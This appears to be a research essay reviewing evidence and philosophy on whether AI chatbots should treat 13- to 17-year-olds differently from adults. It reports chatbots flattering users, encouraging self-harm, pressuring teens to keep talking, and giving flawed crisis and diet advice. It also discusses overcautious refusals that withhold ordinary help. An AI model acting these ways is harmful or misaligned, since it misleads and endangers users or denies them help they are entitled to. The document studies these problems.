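| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 |

Adolescents in Kim and colleagues' study probably found the transparent chatbot somewhat less helpful than the more human-like one. Kim and colleagues conclude that the two were similarly helpful, because the difference wasn't statistically significant after they adjusted for background characteristics. But the gap in helpfulness, 0.41 points, is larger than the gap in trust, which was significant. Given how much the ratings varied, the unadjusted gap in helpfulness is more than three standard errors from zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A company that makes its chatbot less human-like might therefore make it seem less helpful to adolescents.

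The adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot had poorer family relationships, as rated by their parents, than those who preferred the transparent one. They also reported more stress and anxiety. Their relationships with other children were worse than those of adolescents who liked both chatbots equally. Parents' ratings of depression did not clearly differ.

Adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot had close to average anxiety. They scored 51.3 on a scale where the average for young people is 50 and the standard deviation is 10, while those who preferred the transparent chatbot were less anxious than average, at 44.9. Kim and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they describe the first group as socially and emotionally vulnerable. Two-thirds of the adolescents preferred the relational chatbot, so that preference is also a poor indicator of who is at risk.

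Reading a transcript is also very different from using a chatbot. The participants spent a few minutes on someone else's fairly mild problem. They didn't describe a problem of their own, get a reply or come back the next night. The experiment therefore can't show whether a warm chatbot makes teenagers dependent, leads them to confide less in friends, or comforts them when they are desperate. It also can't separate the effects of warmth from those of claiming to have feelings, because the relational chatbot did both and Kim and colleagues didn't test one that was warm without claiming to care.

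### How many teenagers report harm

Criminal justice researchers Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin surveyed 3,466 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 about 13 kinds of harmful experience with chatbots. Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily* reports that 47.1% had experienced at least one. About 23% had felt manipulated or pressured, and nearly a third said a chatbot had asked for personal information in a way that made them uncomfortable. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review by Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026), reports that 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves and 13.0% said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts.

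The university's announcement gives the 47.1% once as a share of chatbot users and once as a share of all the teenagers surveyed. Gallagher (2026), in *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions*, gives it as a share of users. On that reading, it would be about 28% of all the teenagers surveyed, since 60.2% of them had used a chatbot.

The survey measures what teenagers say happened, and nobody compared their answers with their chatbot conversations. A teenager might count a line from a violent story as encouragement, or forget a real case. Some people also answer surveys as a joke, which distorts estimates of rare experiences most. If 5% of respondents had ticked every harm for fun, they would account for a third of the reports of encouraged self-harm.

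Some of the other answers in the harms survey are hard to reconcile with the earlier evidence. In that survey, 49.2% of chatbot users, or about 30% of all the teenagers, said they used chatbots for emotional or mental health support, and boys were more likely to say so than girls. In the November 2025 survey by McBain and colleagues, only 19.2% had asked for mental health advice, and girls and young women had about twice the odds of having done so as boys and young men. More than a third of users in the harms survey reported romantic companionship, but only 15% of the users whose typing Maheux and colleagues analyzed had engaged in romantic roleplay. Different questions, ages and apps may explain these gaps, but the gaps are a reason not to treat any one percentage as exact.

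On the other hand, embarrassed teenagers may hide bad experiences. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* also describes tests in which chatbots gave invented teenage users dangerous replies about self-harm, so the reports are believable. Even if only a tenth of the reports of encouraged self-harm were accurate, chatbots would have encouraged about one in 70 teenage users to harm themselves, which is far too many for a product used by millions.

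Thirteen-year-olds reported several of the harms more often than older teenagers. This is some evidence for protecting 13-year-olds more than 17-year-olds. It doesn't support a boundary at 18, because the survey included no adults, who might have reported just as many harms.

### Do chatbots relieve distress?

The best evidence of benefit comes from chatbots built to improve health. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* (Feng, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 randomized trials with 29,637 participants and combined the results of 26. On average, the chatbots reduced distress by 0.35 standard deviations. If distress follows a bell curve, the average person with a chatbot ended up less distressed than about 64% of people in the comparison groups. The effects on depression (0.43) and anxiety (0.37) were similar, but the effect on healthy behavior was only 0.11.

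Results depend on the type of chatbot. Scripted systems either follow fixed rules or choose from a set of prepared replies, and researchers call the second kind retrieval-based. Generative systems such as ChatGPT compose new replies. Feng and colleagues found consistent benefits for retrieval-based systems, while the results for generative ones were promising but inconclusive. A company therefore can't cite the average effect as evidence that its general assistant helps distressed teenagers.

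The review also covers ages 15 to 39, and a trial qualified if most of its participants, or their average age, fell in that range. Its average result may be better evidence about university students than about 15-year-olds, and no evidence about 12-year-olds. Some comparison groups received another form of help, but others were only on a waiting list, which can make a treatment look better than it is.

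The search for trials ended in January 2025. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026), a later review of 58 sources on users of all ages, reached a similar conclusion. It found the strongest support for short-term relief from therapeutic chatbots, while the evidence that companion chatbots lastingly reduce loneliness was still emerging.

The high ratings in the surveys by McBain and colleagues don't fill this gap. The researchers warn that users may find a chatbot helpful because it flatters them. For example, a teenager could rate a conversation as helpful because the chatbot agreed that all her friends were against her.

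### Which comes first, distress or reliance?

Teenagers might rely on chatbots more because they are troubled, or relying on chatbots might make their troubles worse. A September 2026 review by Nagata and colleagues found that most studies measured teenagers' troubles and their reliance on chatbots at a single point in time, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

One study followed Chinese adolescents over time and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence didn't predict worse mental health later. The teenagers' wish to escape or to find social connection explained part of the link between anxiety or depression and later dependence. This is evidence against the simple worry that chatbots make healthy teenagers depressed. But the study wasn't limited to generative AI, so it may not apply to today's companion chatbots. The average result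 could also hide serious harm to a small number of users.

In a study of young adults that the review describes, those who used generative AI for emotional support had more depression and anxiety, while those who used it for learning had less. People who are distressed have more reason to seek emotional support, so this doesn't show that getting it from AI caused their distress.

An experiment in the same review gives clearer evidence of cause and effect. Adolescents took more risks when a virtual character encouraged risk-taking and fewer when the character discouraged it. So encouragement from software can influence teenagers, as it does from friends, although a character in an experiment differs from an assistant that a teenager has used for months.

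### The missing comparison with adults

Most of these studies show that chatbots can affect adolescents, but not that they affect adolescents differently from adults. An age tier grounded in developmental science requires evidence of that difference. If a warm style raised trust by 0.3 points among both 13-year-olds and 40-year-olds, for example, that would be a reason for a rule that covers everyone. A larger effect on the 13-year-olds would be a reason to treat them differently.

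Kim and colleagues had both parents and their children rate two chatbots for human-likeness, trust and closeness, but the published analysis uses only the children's ratings. Comparing the two sets of ratings would show whether a warm style affects the children's trust more than their parents'. The test would still be imperfect, because the conversation was about a schoolchild's problem.

The parents' preferences are harder to use as an adult comparison because the paper describes the chatbot they were choosing as one for their child in one passage and one for their own lives in another. If they were choosing for themselves, most adults wanted the warm chatbot too, but if they were choosing for their children, the result shows what parents think is good for a child.

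Nagata and colleagues describe a study of adults aged 18 to 59 in which socially anxious participants were more likely to use conversational AI in problematic ways, partly because they were lonely and dwelt on their problems. This resembles the pattern among the Chinese adolescents. Loneliness may therefore predict reliance on a chatbot better than age does, but separate studies with different questions can't establish this.

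A company could still protect only teenagers from a risk that adults face equally. It might think that adults have a right to take the risk, or that the same harm is worse early in life. The first reason is a value judgment, and the second would need evidence about long-term effects, which these studies don't provide.

### What the American Psychological Association recommends

The American Psychological Association, which reviewed an early draft of OpenAI's teen rules, published an advisory on AI and adolescents in June 2025. One of its ten recommendations is that AI for adolescents should differ from AI for adults. The association argues that adolescents may struggle to tell simulated empathy from human understanding, and are therefore likely to have "heightened trust in, and susceptibility to, influence from AI-generated characters" (quoted in Gallagher, 2025, *How AI Can Impact Adolescent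 Well-Being*).

Developmental psychology makes this prediction reasonable, but the studies of chatbot use described here don't test it by comparing adolescents with adults. In the wheel experiment by Haddad and colleagues, peers' advice swayed adults more than adolescents in the riskiest gambles.

Other recommendations have more direct support. The association recommends healthy boundaries in simulated relationships, and Kim and colleagues showed that a chatbot's style changes how close adolescents feel to it, though they didn't show that a cooler style prevents dependence. The advice to limit harmful content fits the harms that teenagers report, and it doesn't depend on adolescents differing from adults. The recommendations to protect young people's data and images rest more on their rights and the risk of misuse than on findings about how teenagers respond to chatbots.

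The American Psychological Association's later *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025), published in November, addresses consumers of all ages. It advises people not to use chatbots as a replacement for therapy, and says that research on general-purpose chatbots for mental health has used "methods that do not allow for strong conclusions". It also asks developers to remind users that they are talking to an AI, encourage breaks, limit the chatbot's memory and make it less human-like. ChatGPT's teen version includes several such measures, so OpenAI can cite the association to support them, but not to justify limiting them to teenagers.

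The association's advice also gives no reason for ending a teen tier at 18. The June advisory defines adolescence as ages 10 to 25 and calls age "not a foolproof marker for maturity or psychological competence", according to UNC School of Education's *Espelage joins APA advisory panel in report calling for guardrails* (2025). ChatGPT treats 20-year-olds as adults, though they are adolescents by that definition.

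## Which differences in an assistant's behavior does the evidence support?

The case for treating teenagers differently is fairly good for some functions and very weak for others. A 16-year-old's tendency to take risks in front of friends, for example, has no bearing on whether an assistant should explain how a vaccine works. For each of nine functions, the table gives the smallest change in behavior that would address the main risk to a user aged 13 to 17. A larger change would take something useful away from the teenager without adding much protection.

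The grades describe the support for making each change for teenagers. "Direct" means researchers tested chatbots with adolescents, or with requests written as if by adolescents, and found the problem or a benefit from the change. "Inferred" means the evidence comes from another setting, such as clinics or laboratory games. The remaining changes are either precautions, where the case depends on how bad the harm would be, or value judgments about what is right for minors. A rule that helps teenagers may help adults just as much, so the last column covers adults separately.

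| Function | Main risk to a teenager | Smallest change that would address it | Support for the change | Do adults need it too? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health and safety facts | Underrating a rare but serious harm | Give the same facts and describe rare harms concretely | Inferred | Less clearly |
| Schoolwork | Copying answers instead of learning | Start with hints and give the answer after an attempt | Direct | Yes, when they are studying |
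| Advice on calm decisions | Following advice that doesn't fit the situation | Ask about the situation first; explain more to younger teens | Inferred below 16, little support above | Yes, the questions |
| Acute distress | A missed warning sign | Ask about immediate safety and help find a person to contact | Direct for the missed signs, inferred for the choice of person | Yes |
| Dangerous activities | Injury, especially when friends are keen | Give safety facts without encouragement or instructions | Inferred | Yes, the lack of encouragement |
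| Dieting and body image | Undereating or an eating disorder | Give ordinary nutrition advice and leave calorie targets to a professional | Direct for the flawed plans, precaution for refusing | Some do |
| Romantic or companion roleplay | Sexual content, or reliance on a simulated partner | Don't play the user's partner | Value judgment for sex, precaution for romance | Not as a ban |
| Memory and prompts to keep talking | Difficulty stopping | Let users see and delete memories; never make them feel guilty for leaving | Inferred from companion apps | Yes |
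| Notices to parents | Danger that no adult knows about, or silence for fear of a notice | Send alerts only for serious danger and explain this in advance | Inferred from clinics | No |

### Facts, schoolwork and calm decisions

The research gives no good reason to withhold ordinary health facts from teenagers. In the experiment by Rosenbaum and colleagues, adolescents gave too little weight to rare outcomes they had read about. An assistant can address this by describing what alcohol poisoning looks like and when to call an ambulance. *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"* (Cha, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) criticizes safety tests that would flag the question "What happens if someone drinks too much alcohol at a party?" as inappropriate, and points out that there is nothing wrong with a young person asking it.

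Cha and colleagues also showed chatbot replies to 19 social workers, therapists and other professionals who work with vulnerable young people. In one scenario, the user asked about an overdose, apparently to help someone else. One professional worried that a reply listing dangerous doses could serve as instructions. An assistant can avoid this by giving the warning signs and the emergency number without the doses.

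The evidence is strongest for schoolwork. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment with nearly a thousand high school students practicing math. Access to an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot raised practice grades by 48%, but when the students who had it later worked without it, their grades were 17% lower than those of students who had never had access. A tutoring version designed to protect learning raised practice grades by 127% and removed most of the later loss.

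An experiment with undergraduates supports having AI assistants tutor high school students, but not stopping at 18. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) let about half of 211 students, chosen at random, use AI while they studied a new topic and wrote an essay. Those students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the rest on a test immediately afterward and 3.9 points higher a week later. The gains lasted for students who used AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. However, students chose how to use it, so these two groups may have differed from the start.

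The two experiments differed in subject and task as well as in students' ages, so they don't establish that unrestricted AI harms high school students and helps undergraduates. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) found that students learning mathematical proofs got higher homework scores when they had earlier access to AI, but did no better on the next exam. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) tested tools including coaches that guide students' reasoning without giving the answer. Whether the user is trying to learn therefore seems to matter more than age. For example, a 30-year-old in an evening course may need hints instead of answers, but a 16-year-old formatting a club newsletter doesn't.

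When a 17-year-old calmly weighs an apprenticeship against university, tests of reasoning give little reason to advise them differently from a 20-year-old. A 13-year-old may need shorter explanations and more help comparing the options. Both benefit if the assistant first asks about their situation. One chatbot advised a user who was short of food to talk to a parent, and a professional objected that the parent might be struggling with addiction. An adult with a violent partner could get equally bad advice from an assistant that assumed the home was safe.

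### Distress, danger and dieting

Telling a chatbot that the user is a teenager doesn't fix its most serious failures in a crisis. *SAFE-Teen* found that the teen prompt reduced the overall failure rate on clinicians' safety criteria from 43.3% to 24.9%. But chatbots still failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of cases, and the failure rate for self-harm stayed close to 75%. These rates are high partly because a chatbot was counted as failing a scenario if it failed any version of it. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* found that chatbots have become much better at responding to explicit statements, which is consistent with these results because direct statements are easier to recognize than hints.

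Another result from the same evaluation suggests a better remedy than an age label. For the nine chatbots that saved their reasoning text, the researchers compared it with the replies. Replies failed 66% of the time when the reasoning didn't identify the risk, 58% when it identified the risk but left out necessary steps, and 14% when it included them all. Some of this difference may arise because the risks that chatbots identify are easier to handle. Still, it supports giving the assistant specific steps, such as asking whether the user is safe now and who could be with them. When chatbots deliberately skipped a step, they almost always did so because the teenager had already refused help, so the instructions should also cover what to do after a refusal.

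Those steps apply at any age, but the choice of person to contact is specific to teenagers. A school counselor is an obvious choice for a 14-year-old, and a small difference in wording may affect whether the teenager goes. One professional interviewed by Cha and colleagues thought that telling children school staff must report abuse would frighten many of them away. The same person doubted that a child in a relationship with an adult would call a sexual assault hotline, because the child might not think of the relationship as violent. These are expert opinions about single replies, and nobody measured whether children called.

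Most of the evidence on dangerous activities comes from games played with friends. It supports warning three 15-year-olds about the dangers of climbing onto a roof, without encouraging them or explaining how to get up there. In SAFE-Teen, a prompt reduced failures involving help with substance misuse from 56% to 22%. When simulated teenagers pushed back against a limit, these failures rose by 11.9 percentage points without the prompt and by 4.0 points with it. A rule against helping with drugs is therefore of limited use if the user can argue the assistant out of it. OpenAI's additional limits on weapons information for teens are a precaution, because the risk-taking studies don't show that a 17-year-old is more likely than a 19-year-old to misuse it.

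Dieting is one of the few areas in which researchers have checked the advice itself. Bilen, Kalkan and Yılmaz Önal (2026), in *Artificial intelligence diet plans underestimate nutrient intake compared to dietitians in adolescents*, asked five chatbots for weight-loss plans for four invented 15-year-olds, two overweight and two obese. The plans averaged 695 kilocalories a day less than a dietitian's, which already included a cut of about 500 for the obese teenagers. Every request gave the user's age, so mistaking the users for adults doesn't explain the error. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

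The extra energy needed for growth explains very little of this gap. In the formula the dietitian used, growth requires 2 kilocalories for each gram of weight gained. For a 15-year-old who gains 5 kilograms a year, that is about 27 kilocalories a day. A plan this far below a dietitian's could therefore be bad for an adult too. Eating disorders are another reason for caution with teenagers. Bilen and colleagues cite a survey of 315 Bulgarian students aged 15 to 19 in which 10.5% reported unhealthy weight control, such as vomiting after meals or using laxatives.

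These findings justify not trusting a chatbot's calorie targets, but they don't show that refusing to give teenagers a target helps them eat better. The rest of the reply matters too. *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas* (Sheen, Mullarkey and colleagues, 2025) tested two chatbots around the start of 2024 with invented users aged 10 and 15. The chatbots discouraged crash diets but didn't ask for more information, even from users with signs of an eating disorder. One suggested drinking water to prevent "unnecessary snacking". Asking why the user wants to lose weight would be a smaller intervention than refusing, and it could reveal much more.

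### Romance, memory and goodbyes

The rule against sexual roleplay with minors is a widely shared value judgment that doesn't need experimental support. The rule against nonsexual romance is more open to dispute. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) warns of reliance that displaces real relationships, but the experiment by Kim and colleagues couldn't test whether a warm chatbot has that effect.

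A narrow precaution would stop the assistant from playing the user's boyfriend or girlfriend but still let it discuss a breakup or help with a love story. A broader ban on romantic topics could be dangerous. In another scenario from Cha and colleagues, a 14-year-old asks for gift ideas for a 33-year-old partner. One chatbot just helped with the gift, which alarmed the professionals. They preferred the reply that raised the age difference, and an assistant that refuses to talk about relationships can't give that reply.

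Companion apps give some idea of why a chatbot can be difficult to leave. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analyzed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had judged likely to be by teenagers. Some users felt guilty when a companion seemed hurt by their absence, even though they knew it was artificial. *When Compliance Is Not Safety* similarly argues that disclosing that a chatbot is an AI doesn't reliably remove its emotional influence during distress. Stopping the chatbot from acting hurt when the user says goodbye would be more effective than disclosure. The posts can't show how common this guilt is, and some of the writers may have been adults.

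Memory is harder to judge because it can both deepen attachment and improve safety. Some users in the Reddit study wrote biographies for their companions and copied in old conversations when the companions forgot them. *SaplingGuard* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that builds a profile of a teenager, including family environment and emotional state, and uses it to rewrite risky requests before a chatbot answers. In simulated conversations, the filter reduced harmful replies from 17.10% to 5.27%. Banning memory for teenagers would rule out this kind of protection. Letting them inspect and delete what the system stores would give them some control over an intimate record.

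### What notices to parents should cover

*Confidentiality Issues and Use of Sexually Transmitted Disease Services* reports one of the few direct comparisons between minors and young adults, from a 2013 to 2015 US survey of people who had had sex. Among 15- to 17-year-olds, 22.6% said they wouldn't seek sexual health care because their parents might find out. Among young adults on a parent's insurance plan, 8.2% of those aged 20 to 22 and 5.4% of those aged 23 to 25 said the same. Minors may therefore be more likely than young adults to miss out on help because of a careless rule about notifying parents.

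An assistant could limit this loss by explaining the rule in two sentences before a teenager confides in it. In *Understanding adolescents’ perspectives on suicide risk screening in primary care*, participants said that uncertainty about what doctors must tell parents made teenagers less likely to disclose suicidal thoughts. *A Matter of Trust*, a review, found that even brief conversations about confidentiality seem to make adolescents more willing to discuss sensitive topics.

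Parents may also overlook the conversations that matter most. *What Parents Can See* (2026) compared Reddit posts by parents and teenagers and found that parents mentioned companion platforms about half as often as teenagers did and wrote less about emotional support. When parents described romantic use, they focused on sexual content. A parent who checks only for sexual messages could miss months of despair, which is another reason to have alerts for serious danger.

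### Protections that adults need too

Flattery is the clearest case for a rule that applies at every age. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than people did. In one experiment, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a flattering chatbot or a less flattering one. Those who talked to the flattering one rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

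Participants also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again, so a company that follows its users' ratings may make the problem worse. The effects hardly changed when Cheng and colleagues accounted for demographics, personality and attitudes toward AI. Flattery may still do more harm to a 14-year-old with few other people to ask, but the experiments give no reason to let an assistant flatter an adult into ending a friendship.

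SAFE-Teen tested chatbots with and without a prompt that gave the user's age and told the chatbot to avoid fostering dependence. When simulated teenagers declined outside help, failures involving emotional dependence rose by 17.6 percentage points without the prompt and by 1.6 points with it. We can't tell which part of the prompt helped. If it was the instruction about dependence, a company could use it for users of all ages.

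Protections that apply to everyone also cover minors whom the company mistakes for adults. Whatever a person's age, the assistant can disagree honestly, respond carefully to signs that they may be suicidal, and let them end a conversation without making them feel guilty. None of this takes away anything an adult has good reason to want. Adults have a claim to turn off some other protections, such as tutoring by default or limits on romantic roleplay. For these, everyone could start with the same settings, which only adults could change.

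### One teen tier or two?

A single tier from 13 to 17 groups users whose reasoning ability differs considerably. Cognitive capacity leveled off at about 16 in the eleven-country survey, so 16 is a reasonable age at which to split the tier for decisions made calmly.

Younger teenagers also seem to have more problems with chatbots. Thirteen-year-olds reported several harms more often than older teenagers, and Maheux and colleagues, who analyzed users' typing, found that sexual roleplay was more common among the younger ones. Privacy is another reason to divide the tier. *Understanding of and Barriers to Electronic Health Record Patient Portal Access* found that 13- to 15-year-olds were more confident than 16- to 18-year-olds that doctors would keep their conversations confidential. The same alert policy may therefore put off older teenagers more than younger ones. A divided tier could limit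 alerts to threats to life starting at age 16, while keeping the rules on stunts and roleplay the same until 18.

The case for a single teen tier is partly practical, because a second boundary would require finer age estimates and give parents and teenagers two sets of rules to learn. Splitting the tier at 16 would also add little if the company makes only the small changes in the table, since a 13-year-old would already get health facts and a 17-year-old would already get ordinary advice. A split helps most when the teen rules are too strict, and relaxing them for all teenagers may be the better solution. The main exception is alerts to parents, because a 17-year-old has a stronger claim to privacy than a younger teenager, even when the rule for alerts is narrow.

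Neither design solves the problem at the upper end, because psychosocial maturity doesn't jump at 18. At the average rate of increase in the eleven-country survey, a typical 17-year-old is about 0.2 standard deviations above a 13-year-old in maturity but only 0.1 below a 19-year-old. Peers also increased risk-taking among 18- to 22-year-olds in Gardner and Steinberg's driving game. So if hot decisions justify a rule for 17-year-olds, nearly the same rule would be justified for 19-year-olds.

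Companies can respond by extending to adults the protections that barely inconvenience them, such as not encouraging a dangerous stunt. Withholding a diet plan or details about weapons is a greater burden on adults, and ending such restrictions at 18 rests on the value judgment that adults are entitled to take those risks.

### Does refusal send teenagers somewhere worse?

If one assistant refuses to help a teenager, they can ask another. *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* found that all 10 general assistants it examined had a content policy on self-harm, but only 7 of the 15 companion chatbots did. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes how easily young people could sign up for Character.AI with a false age. Refusal may also discourage teenagers who don't look elsewhere. One professional whom Cha and colleagues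 interviewed feared that a refusal would confirm a lonely teenager's belief that they can't rely on anyone for help.

Defenders of precaution can reply that some harms are irreversible and that even a short delay may stop an impulsive act. For example, a user who has just failed a test might ask where to find high bridges. A search engine would also give the locations, but an assistant that lists them removes a delay when the user may be about to act on impulse. This argument is much weaker for a question about contraception, where delay can cause harm.

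Which side is right about a given function depends on where teenagers go when the assistant refuses them and how dangerous those sources are. Suppose the alternative source is twice as likely to lead to harm as the assistant's answer, and teenagers who give up come to no harm. Refusal then reduces harm only if fewer than half of the refused teenagers turn to that source. If the source is four times as likely to lead to harm, the limit is a quarter. Studies of chatbot replies can't measure these numbers because they don't track what happens after the conversation.

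Assistants can also do something between refusing and complying. *CR4T* (2026) proposes rewriting both unsafe replies and refusals into guidance suited to adolescents. Tan and colleagues instead use a filter that changes the request and is designed to preserve its legitimate purpose. They leave the broader trade-off between safety and usefulness to future research, so a teenager might still find the safer answer useless and go elsewhere.

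A randomized trial could settle much of this. With consent and clinical supervision, researchers could assign teenagers who ask for diet advice to receive either a plain refusal or a safe partial answer with an explanation. They would then record whether the teenagers gave up, asked an adult, used another chatbot or claimed to be older, and check their eating some weeks later. If most refused teenagers gave up or talked to someone they trusted, and ate no worse, that would favor refusal. If many moved to a less careful service and ate worse, the partial answer would be the safer policy. Including 18- to 20-year-olds would show whether the better reply changes at 18.

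## What makes an age line fair, and what makes it arbitrary?

Such a trial could show how a refusal affects 17-year-olds and 19-year-olds. If it affected both groups the same way, a company would still have to decide whether it may refuse the younger group and help the older one. That depends on whether age matters morally in itself or only as a rough sign of maturity.

Most philosophers who defend treating children differently from adults hold what Franklin-Hall (2013), in *On Becoming an Adult*, calls the Standard View. On this view, adults may overrule children for their own good because children can't yet reason or control themselves well enough, and age matters only because these abilities tend to come with it. This works well for a 6-year-old but is harder to apply to a 16-year-old who reasons as clearly and controls herself as well as an ordinary adult. There must be many such teenagers,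 because ability overlaps so much between ages. If maturity is all that matters, an AI assistant should treat her as an adult whether she asks it to explain the side effects of an antidepressant, write a strict diet plan, or play her boyfriend.

### Why age might matter

In 1980, the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future. Millum explains in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* that this right consists of what Feinberg called rights-in-trust. A two-month-old can't yet walk down a public sidewalk, but someone who cut off the infant's legs would already have violated the infant's future right to do so. In the same way, parents can violate a child's future right to choose a religion or a career before the child is able to choose either.

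This gives an assistant a reason not to help a child do something that would permanently narrow her adult life, such as starving herself until her bones weaken. That reason doesn't apply to explaining an antidepressant, which closes off none of her options. But Feinberg also held that respect for mature adults forbids us to override their present choices to protect their future options. If the 16-year-old is already mature in the relevant sense, her right to an open future gives the assistant no reason to overrule her, even about the diet, and her age again matters only as a sign of ability.

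It is also unclear how open a future has to be. Feinberg sometimes wrote as if children should reach adulthood with as many options as possible, which no parent can arrange. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* gives the example of a gifted child whose intensive musical training rules out other careers. If children are entitled only to a reasonable range of options, we need another principle to decide which options count, and Millum concludes that the right to an open future then adds nothing to that principle. In a later article, *No right to an open future*, Millum adds that whatever is sound in such claims rests on the child's interests or on less controversial rights. A company defending a rule about diets could cite the risk to the teenager's health instead.

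In *Childhood and Personhood* (2003), the philosopher Tamar Schapiro argues that, unlike adults, children don't yet make choices that are fully their own. If they merely chose badly, we would owe them advice but could not give them orders, because adults have the right to make bad choices, including refusing treatment that would save their lives. She is responding to Howard Cohen, who drew this conclusion. He wanted children to have the same rights as adults and proposed giving them advisers, much as adults hire lawyers.

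She compares childhood to severe depression. If a depressed friend decides to quit a job she normally enjoys, we might be entitled to stop her, even by tricking her, because the decision comes from the illness and isn't really her own. A child's decisions aren't yet her own either, because she hasn't worked out which of her desires she endorses.

This describes a toddler who insists on thin pajamas on a cold night much better than it describes the 16-year-old. If she has steady values and wants to understand her medication, the decision to ask seems entirely her own. In *What is a child?* (1999), Schapiro suggested that children gain authority over one area of life at a time, which could have given the 16-year-old the final say about her medication but not about everything else. Schapiro revised this in 2003, arguing that adults have authority over children as a class and should base the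 freedoms they give them on how well children are likely to choose. That leaves open why a 16-year-old with a settled character still belongs to the class. *What is a child*, an essay from PLATO, a group that promotes philosophy in schools, expresses similar doubt that people develop a unified self at the ages when we ordinarily start calling them adults.

Schapiro's account is more useful as a guide to how adults should restrict children. Under it, adults must, as far as possible, justify a restriction with a principle the child could one day adopt. "I don't set calorie targets for people who are still growing" meets this requirement, but "I can't help with that" doesn't.

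### Being at the beginning of a life

Franklin-Hall rejects the Standard View. He imagines a parent who admits that their 16-year-old is more mature than their 22-year-old, but still feels entitled to be stricter with the 16-year-old. Franklin-Hall thinks the parent can be right, because the 16-year-old is at the beginning of life.

His argument depends on distinguishing making particular choices from making a life, which includes choosing one's work, family, values and way of living. Strict control over a 40-year-old interrupts a life already under way. Similar control over a 16-year-old delays the start of an independent life by a couple of years, and everyone knows when it will end. Because everyone goes through this period, the control doesn't give anyone a lower status over a whole lifetime.

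Franklin-Hall considers the age of majority largely a convention, which a society may set wherever it best helps young people enter adult life. This helps to justify an age such as 18, even though people don't suddenly mature at that age. But there are limits on where a society can set it. People need enough time left to start a family, for example, and it seems unfair to draft them into the army before they can vote.

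Franklin-Hall also sets conditions on how adults may use their authority. They must act out of real concern for the young person, expect the restriction to benefit her, and leave her an adequate range of options when she grows up. They may not force her to violate her deepest moral or religious convictions. They also may not overrule her if she would do best deciding for herself, even if only by learning from her mistakes.

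Under these conditions, the assistant should explain the antidepressant, because ignorance doesn't benefit the 16-year-old. It may refuse to write the diet plan if refusing is likely to protect her health, even if it would write one for an equally sensible adult. It may refuse to play her boyfriend if the roleplay is likely to harm her. Researchers haven't yet established that nonsexual romantic roleplay is likely to do so. The argument is weakest for decisions that can't wait until she turns 18, such as what to do about a pregnancy.

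The argument also applies better to parents and schools than to companies. Parents usually know their child and want what is good for her. A company that refuses a request mainly to avoid a lawsuit isn't acting out of concern for the user, although its rule might still help her.

### Guidance that recedes

The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child uses both a fixed age and children's gradual development. It defines a child as anyone under 18, unless the law that applies to the child sets an earlier age of majority. Under Article 5, states are to respect parents' responsibility to guide children in a way that fits their evolving capacities. Article 12 gives children who can form their own views the right to express those views in all matters that affect them, and to have them given weight according to the child's "age and maturity".

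The Committee on the Rights of the Child (2023), which monitors the treaty, says in a statement on Article 5 that parents' direction should turn into reminders and advice and later into an exchange between equals, with no fixed point at which this happens. It also warns adults not to use children's immaturity as an excuse for authoritarian restrictions. An assistant that followed these ideas would discuss the diet with the competent 16-year-old almost as it would with an adult. It would ask about her reasons and take her answers seriously, even if it still declined to write the plan.

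However, Article 5 concerns parents and others responsible for a child. Varadan (2019), in *The Principle of Evolving Capacities under the UN Convention*, points out that the treaty uses the phrase "evolving capacities" only twice, both times about parental guidance. The committee has since used it more than 80 times in its general comments, which interpret the treaty. A company that cites the principle is therefore applying a standard meant for families without most of what parents know about their children.

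### When is an age line arbitrary?

People who call an age limit arbitrary may mean only that the number could have been slightly different. Someone aged 18 years and 1 month differs very little from someone aged 17 years and 11 months. This is a version of the sorites paradox, an ancient puzzle about heaps of sand. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, so it seems that a single remaining grain would still be a heap. Likewise, one more day never seems to make a child mature, so it seems that a child could never become mature, however many days passed.

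Philosophers disagree about where this reasoning goes wrong, but almost none of them accept its conclusion. A 4-year-old and a 40-year-old differ, even though no single day separates childhood from adulthood. The paradox is a good reply to anyone who thinks that teenagers change on their 18th birthday, but it doesn't make 18 a wrong choice for a company that needs a specific age and has good reasons to pick one near 18.

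It does suggest that an assistant's behavior shouldn't change too much in one day. If an assistant refuses to discuss weight loss with 17-year-olds but writes 18-year-olds any diet plan they want, a single birthday changes a lot. The exact date matters much less if 17-year-olds already get nutrition advice and 18-year-olds can also get a calorie target.

Another complaint is that age is a poor proxy for maturity. *Growing with Rights* (2026), a report from UNICEF's research office, Innocenti, states that age alone is "never an adequate proxy" for what a child can do, but accepts that some contexts require fixed legal ages. According to *General comment on adolescence*, a summary of guidance from the Committee on the Rights of the Child, the committee likewise supports specific minimum ages for some matters and wants to remove other age limits entirely.

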